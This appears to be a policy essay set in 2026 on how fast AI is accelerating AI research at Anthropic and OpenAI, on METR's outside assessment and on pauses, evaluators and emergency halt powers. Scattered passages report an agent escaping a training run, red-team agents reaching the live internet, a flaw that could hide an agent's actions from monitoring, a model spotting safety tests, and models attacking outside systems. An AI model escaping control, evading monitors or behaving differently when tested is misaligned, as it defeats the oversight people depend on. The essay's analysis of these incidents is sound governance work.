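Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. In all of them, AI coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic.

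Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked his mathematics when he published it. The result depends heavily on how much programming each line of code represents. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code is only about 2.7 times as much programming.

Asking staff is even less reliable. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though they thought they had been about 20% faster. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but reported a smaller increase in the value of the work. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind.

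An experiment that randomly allows or forbids AI on each task should give a better answer, but it has become harder to run. In a follow-up to the 2025 study, METR (2026) found that the sample was missing some of the keenest AI users and the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so it thought its estimate was probably too low. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

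Outsiders can check a company's claims against public test results without its cooperation. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. Models that reason at length before answering had improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A study of public results also cannot reveal progress a company has made since its last release.

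#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic uses its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, to estimate the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" with people supervising. The company reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high every month. A constant bias would distort the trend less, but the bias might change whenever Anthropic switched to a newer model for the rating. An outside auditor could check for this bias by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

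The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest. Claude also helps people with the other 74%, so the true acceleration could be much larger. Thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to predict that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. For that forecast to hold, the growth seen in a few months of self-assessed data must continue through the tasks that are hardest to automate.

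### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside check so far and drew on nearly all these kinds of evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

#### How the assessment worked

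Anthropic invited METR. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

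METR saw test scores for unreleased models, computing figures for many areas of training, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's methods used that computing. Anthropic also provided staff surveys, figures on code and spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project. METR could hardly have understood so much material without their help, but it was therefore relying on the company's own experts to interpret the company's records.

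METR based its main measurement on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, more than three months before METR's report came out. Thezvi points out that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and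 that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

#### How certain the estimate is

METR's confidence interval does not cover every source of error. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

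METR gives other reasons why the estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could also be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates how useful the models have become in practice. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

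METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR based the 80% figure on judgement rather than direct measurement, so it is much less certain than the rise in test scores.

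In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and faster work by individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. The gap between 12 times per person and roughly twice for the company is about what one would expect if computing, experiments and human decisions still limit the work.

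Interviewees told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering but showed poor research judgement. It also fits an automation index of 26%, if most of the benefit comes from work that people still lead.

METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new data arrived.

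#### Comparison with Anthropic's own statements

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but also said an overall acceleration above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

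| Statement | Acceleration | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 times | Anthropic |
| Private risk report, August | Just under 2 times, possibly more | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2 times | METR, with Anthropic's data |

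None of these figures strictly contradicts the others, since the uncertainty is larger than the differences between them. Neither system card found a sustained doubling of the pace, and METR's range includes values well below 2. But wording matters when a safety framework attaches consequences to a threshold. Readers of "less than 2" might reasonably have imagined 1.3, while the company's private estimate was almost exactly 2.

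In a separate public report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had also crossed the higher threshold, for "dramatic acceleration".

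This correction is the best evidence so far that outside access improves what the public knows. But it came about three months after the risk report. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about six months.

#### What Anthropic removed

The full report METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

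Anthropic did not want to release information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and give others a roadmap. The case for secrecy is stronger than usual here because the missing evidence apparently concerned methods as well as results.

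But METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. An independent economist cannot reinterpret data that Anthropic has removed, so Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate of the feedback loop suffered from a lack of internal figures, still cannot calculate it properly.

A government could read the full version without publishing it. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for such information. Officials and their advisers could then examine METR's reasoning without revealing more to competitors.

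An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined another part of the August report. It had weaker legal protection, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but the company removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, so they had far less secret information to reveal. A company may want to remove more from a review when the evaluator has seen more.

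### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at an AI company with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Unlike a tester who receives one model before launch, an embedded evaluator can notice a new model soon after staff start using it and ask an engineer about a strange result the same day.

On 12 September 2026, in his essay calling for slower progress, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. METR's assessment had started a month earlier. McCandlish described it as separate from this programme but considered it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

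Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's programme gives six METR employees access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything, but customer data, legal matters and model architecture are excluded. METR will publish analyses of risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance.

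These terms are better than those of the autumn assessment, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but how much better depends on how broadly the categories are interpreted. If "architecture" is interpreted to include every explanation for faster progress, the public might again receive a conclusion without the evidence. METR could make the redactions easier to judge by publishing how many passages Anthropic removed under each category.

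Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, including Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face. It plans to divide evaluators into three levels based on their access and whether they need Anthropic's permission to publish. A biology specialist may find dangers that METR would miss. But an evaluator who needs permission to publish provides a much weaker public check, even if the company learns a lot from the work.

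OpenAI has likewise said that it will let third parties evaluate its models. Its programme has the same independence problem as Anthropic's, because a company that chooses its evaluators can favour sympathetic ones and refuse to renew access for those who embarrass it. Evaluators may therefore soften their criticism without anyone asking them to. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators, setting fixed terms and requiring a public explanation if a company ends an appointment early.

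Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further concern. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's evaluators are barred from owning its shares or receiving its funding. Donations fund METR, which does not accept payment for its evaluations, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens that it also uses for engineering and research. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but METR would find much of its work difficult without the companies' goodwill. METR has still said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, which suggests that it has kept a good deal of independence so far.

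Evaluators with continuing access may still misunderstand what they see. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant noticed rust and boric acid but missed the corrosion in the reactor lid. Six evaluators at an AI company with thousands of staff will also have to choose where to look. They would be wise to spend some time on random samples of the company's work as well as on the projects that managers recommend.

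### Whistleblowers

All the other methods depend to some extent on access that a company grants or a law requires. An employee who already knows about an undisclosed model can report it without the company's agreement or a legal requirement. Reuters' story about OpenAI's wiki incident likewise relied partly on unnamed sources.

Employees take a considerable risk when they speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. Even without such terms, an employee whose savings are mainly company shares has a reason to stay quiet before a stock-market listing.

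California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a danger, if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier AI. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what they are doing about the report.

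SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer on an ordinary research team who sees an alarming result, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. It may also be little help to someone who knows only that their company understated how much AI was accelerating its research, since they would have to connect the understatement to a catastrophic risk or show that it was a materially false statement of the kind the law prohibits.

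Anonymity is hard to preserve when few people know the secret. If a company lets only ten researchers use its best model, the leadership can probably guess which of them complained.

An employee may also be wrong, for example after seeing a frightening test result without knowing that colleagues later found an error in the test. An investigator therefore has to verify the claim, and a whistleblower may help most by telling an auditor where to look. In the earlier example, an auditor who inspects 50 of 1,000 projects at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20 that show the undisclosed capability. If a whistleblower named one of those 20, the auditor could start there.

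## What governments and defenders can do once they are told

If an authority receives an accurate report that an unreleased model can break into most well-protected networks, software makers can fix the weaknesses the model exploits. The developer can give defenders access to the model or secure it better, and someone can slow or stop the work. These responses take very different amounts of time, and most are up to companies, not governments.

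| Response | Who decides | Case from 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair exposed software | Its makers, then its users | A flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool | Seven or eight months from corrected code to a new version |
| Give defenders early access | The developer | Project Glasswing | 42 days from first internal use to the announcement |
| Pause work and tighten security | The developer | OpenAI's September pause | 11 days |
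| Order a halt | A government | US export controls on two Claude models | Immediate effect, lifted after 18 days |

### Repairs and early access

A fix can take a long time to reach users after it is written. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents found that attackers could use malicious data to run their own code on systems with Brotli, which much web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing it was a security risk, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. Operators of the affected systems then had to install it.

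Project Glasswing is the best test so far of early access. When the project launched on 7 April, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale attacks using AI more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary, judging by the title of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

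Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, or about 200 each. That figure does not measure how many flaws the partners had patched or how many users had installed the patches. If a model finds flaws faster than programmers can write and test patches, more discoveries will not make anyone safer until the programmers catch up.

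Anthropic then added about 150 organisations. They had about a week before Anthropic put a model of the same class on general release, compared with nine weeks for the first partners. The public model's safeguards may have lengthened the head start for both groups by making the model harder for attackers to use.

Even 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that need protection. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies. Many of these organisations benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software they use, but only if they install the update. Anthropic decided which partners to include, and no law required it to include any.

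The US government has begun to build a wider channel. President Trump's June executive order sets up voluntary reviews of new models and a clearing house to find and repair software flaws. It also tells the Department of Homeland Security to expand access to AI-enabled defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Developers may give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Because this access period is timed to a release, it does not suit models that developers never intend to release.

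### The pauses of 2026

The developer can respond much faster than anyone outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of the company's models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity seems to breach a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

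OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026:

| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during limited internal use | Unknown; reported on 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
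| Training and internal use of its frontier models | An agent's escape from a training run on 20 September | 11 days |

In the first case, staff found the failures only by using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's existing tests had missed them. A rule that required a report only after an alarming test score would not have required one for these failures.

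Anthropic's position was less clear. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two companies' practices were therefore more alike than their public statements suggested.

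In all these cases the company itself decided to stop. The White House knew in advance that OpenAI would delay Astra, but only because OpenAI had volunteered the information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The companies also decided when to start again. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it dealt with these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart 22 days later. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions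 from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A pause also needs a good test of when it is safe to continue. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says that Astra identified safety tests as tests about half the time. She also says that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

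### What safety frameworks promise

Developers write safety frameworks partly to settle such decisions in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help at each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework therefore applies to some unreleased models.

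Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI had not given that rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face, so models below the threshold had already caused the kind of harm that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez says OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection.

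Both companies' reason is understandable. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working gains about 8% during a two-week pause, and automated research could make the gap grow faster. But neither company can see its rivals' unreleased models, so it may misjudge whether it can stop without falling too far behind. A regulator with confidential reports from all the companies would be better able to judge.

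Rules that applied to every company at once would reduce the pressure not to pause. Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule. Under a checkpoint, once a model reaches a dangerous capability, its developer must show that it can control the model before making it more powerful. By then, however, the model exists and somebody could steal it. A limit on training computation applies earlier, but becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

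### Power to order a halt

The US government has already forced one developer to withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

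The order therefore affected use inside the company as well as sales, though it did not bar American employees. Its legal basis was doubtful. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation and that a legal technology firm sued. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

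The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, including a laboratory that sells nothing. An order could be narrow, for instance by allowing work to continue under stronger safeguards. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

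An order would go through several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. To continue the halt, the Secretary issues a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

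Without a renewal, a halt could last up to 135 days. The government would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the developer could then go to court, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day.

This power is limited to "imminent" catastrophic risks, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, so faster research alone would not justify a halt. The bill would also restrain the government by making these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

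After a first look at the bill, the blogger thezvi worried in *AI #179 Part 2* that its other rules would depend on an official appointed by the Secretary. If that official were uninterested, nobody else could enforce those rules, because the bill would displace state laws. The emergency power would similarly depend on whether one Secretary was willing to use it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte.

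A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down dangerous models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model with very high training costs. Thezvi points out that a new model would start out exempt because it has no revenue yet. A model that a company never sells might stay exempt permanently.

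### The case against extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, but asked what would follow if they were wrong. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the opposing view that self-improving AI could strain economies and laws, and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Thompson accepts that AI has affected jobs slowly so far, but he worries about dangers that even developers do not foresee. He argues that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market.

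Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. These marks are matters of degree, and the more a measure has them, the stronger the justification it needs.

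They argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it relies on a single point of control. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. Restricting access also takes great effort. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, even though bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

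Kapoor and Narayanan's third objection is that restrictions may escalate. If an early one fails, governments may go on to license models, ban open weights or restrict the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and online commerce came to depend on encryption.

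Kapoor and Narayanan object to some measures more than others. They consider voluntary evaluation before release only mildly extraordinary, and they accept that it could give defenders time.

Most of this dispute is about whether companies may sell a model. Thompson's proposed remedy would not affect a model that its developer keeps in-house, and some of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections are weaker for such a model. Restricting a product's maker because a criminal misused it burdens someone who did not commit the crime, but a developer is responsible when its own agent breaks into a hospital during a test. Halting that test is also less brittle than banning open models, because it does not depend on keeping the capability from spreading. The risk of escalation remains, since officials who can stop one experiment may soon want to require approval for all of them.

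Their three marks can be applied roughly as follows:

| Measure | Restricts before harm | Burdens others | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to report on internal models | Very little | Very little | No |
| The June export controls | Yes | Yes, including customers | Largely |
| An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Depends on the danger | No, if Congress passes the bill |
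| A licence for every new model | Yes | Yes | No, if a legislature creates it |

### Resilience or precaution

A critic could say that resilience becomes precaution once it requires reports before release and a power to stop internal work. Marchant and Stevens place resilience after harm, whereas these measures come before it. Reporting may also lead to control, because officials who know of a serious danger will come under pressure to stop it, but can only warn people if they have no power to act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes the Act as mainly a "visibility bill", but one with "a big stick attached".

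A duty to inform restricts a developer far less than a licence does, because the developer can keep working while officials read its report instead of waiting until someone is satisfied that the work is safe. Mistakes also do much less harm. Suppose officials receive 20 alarming reports, of which 19 are false alarms. If they only investigate, the false alarms take up some staff time. If they halt the work for 45 days each time, companies lose 855 days of research to false alarms. The halts might still be worth it if the twentieth report concerned a catastrophe, which is the usual argument for precaution.

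The reply works for reporting but only partly for orders to halt research. Marchant and Stevens include emergency powers among the tools of resilience, and a temporary order that the government has to justify is much milder than a licence. But an official who stops an experiment before anyone is hurt is still taking precautions. Gradualists who support this power should accept that it is an exception to resilience, like the one Marchant and Stevens made for research on contagious influenza. Gradualists could limit the exception to dangers that defenders outside the laboratory cannot contain.

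Which dangers these are depends on what early notice allows people to do:

| Harm | How early notice helps | What a halt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a similar model to attack software | Makers and users can repair systems first | Little, because other developers catch up |
| Someone steals the model | The developer can tighten security and defenders can prepare | Little, unless it also secures or deletes the weights |
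| An employee seeks help with a biological weapon | Suppliers can improve their screening of orders | It can cut off the employee's access |
| An agent attacks outsiders during a test | Victims can prepare only if they know what to expect | It can stop the attack |
| A model corrupts the training of its successor | Outside experts can look for the damage | It can stop the training before the damage spreads |
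| Automated research outpaces regulators | Officials can prepare rules and staff | It gives them more time, if rivals stop too |
| A company gains too much power | Competitors, courts and the public can resist | It can stop the company from extending its lead |

Early notice alone does little to limit damage inside a laboratory or an attack already under way, because someone still has to stop the model. The developer can usually do this fastest, perhaps within an hour if its monitoring works. A government would need to hear of the danger while the developer still controlled the model, because an order to the developer will not stop a copy that has already left its computers.
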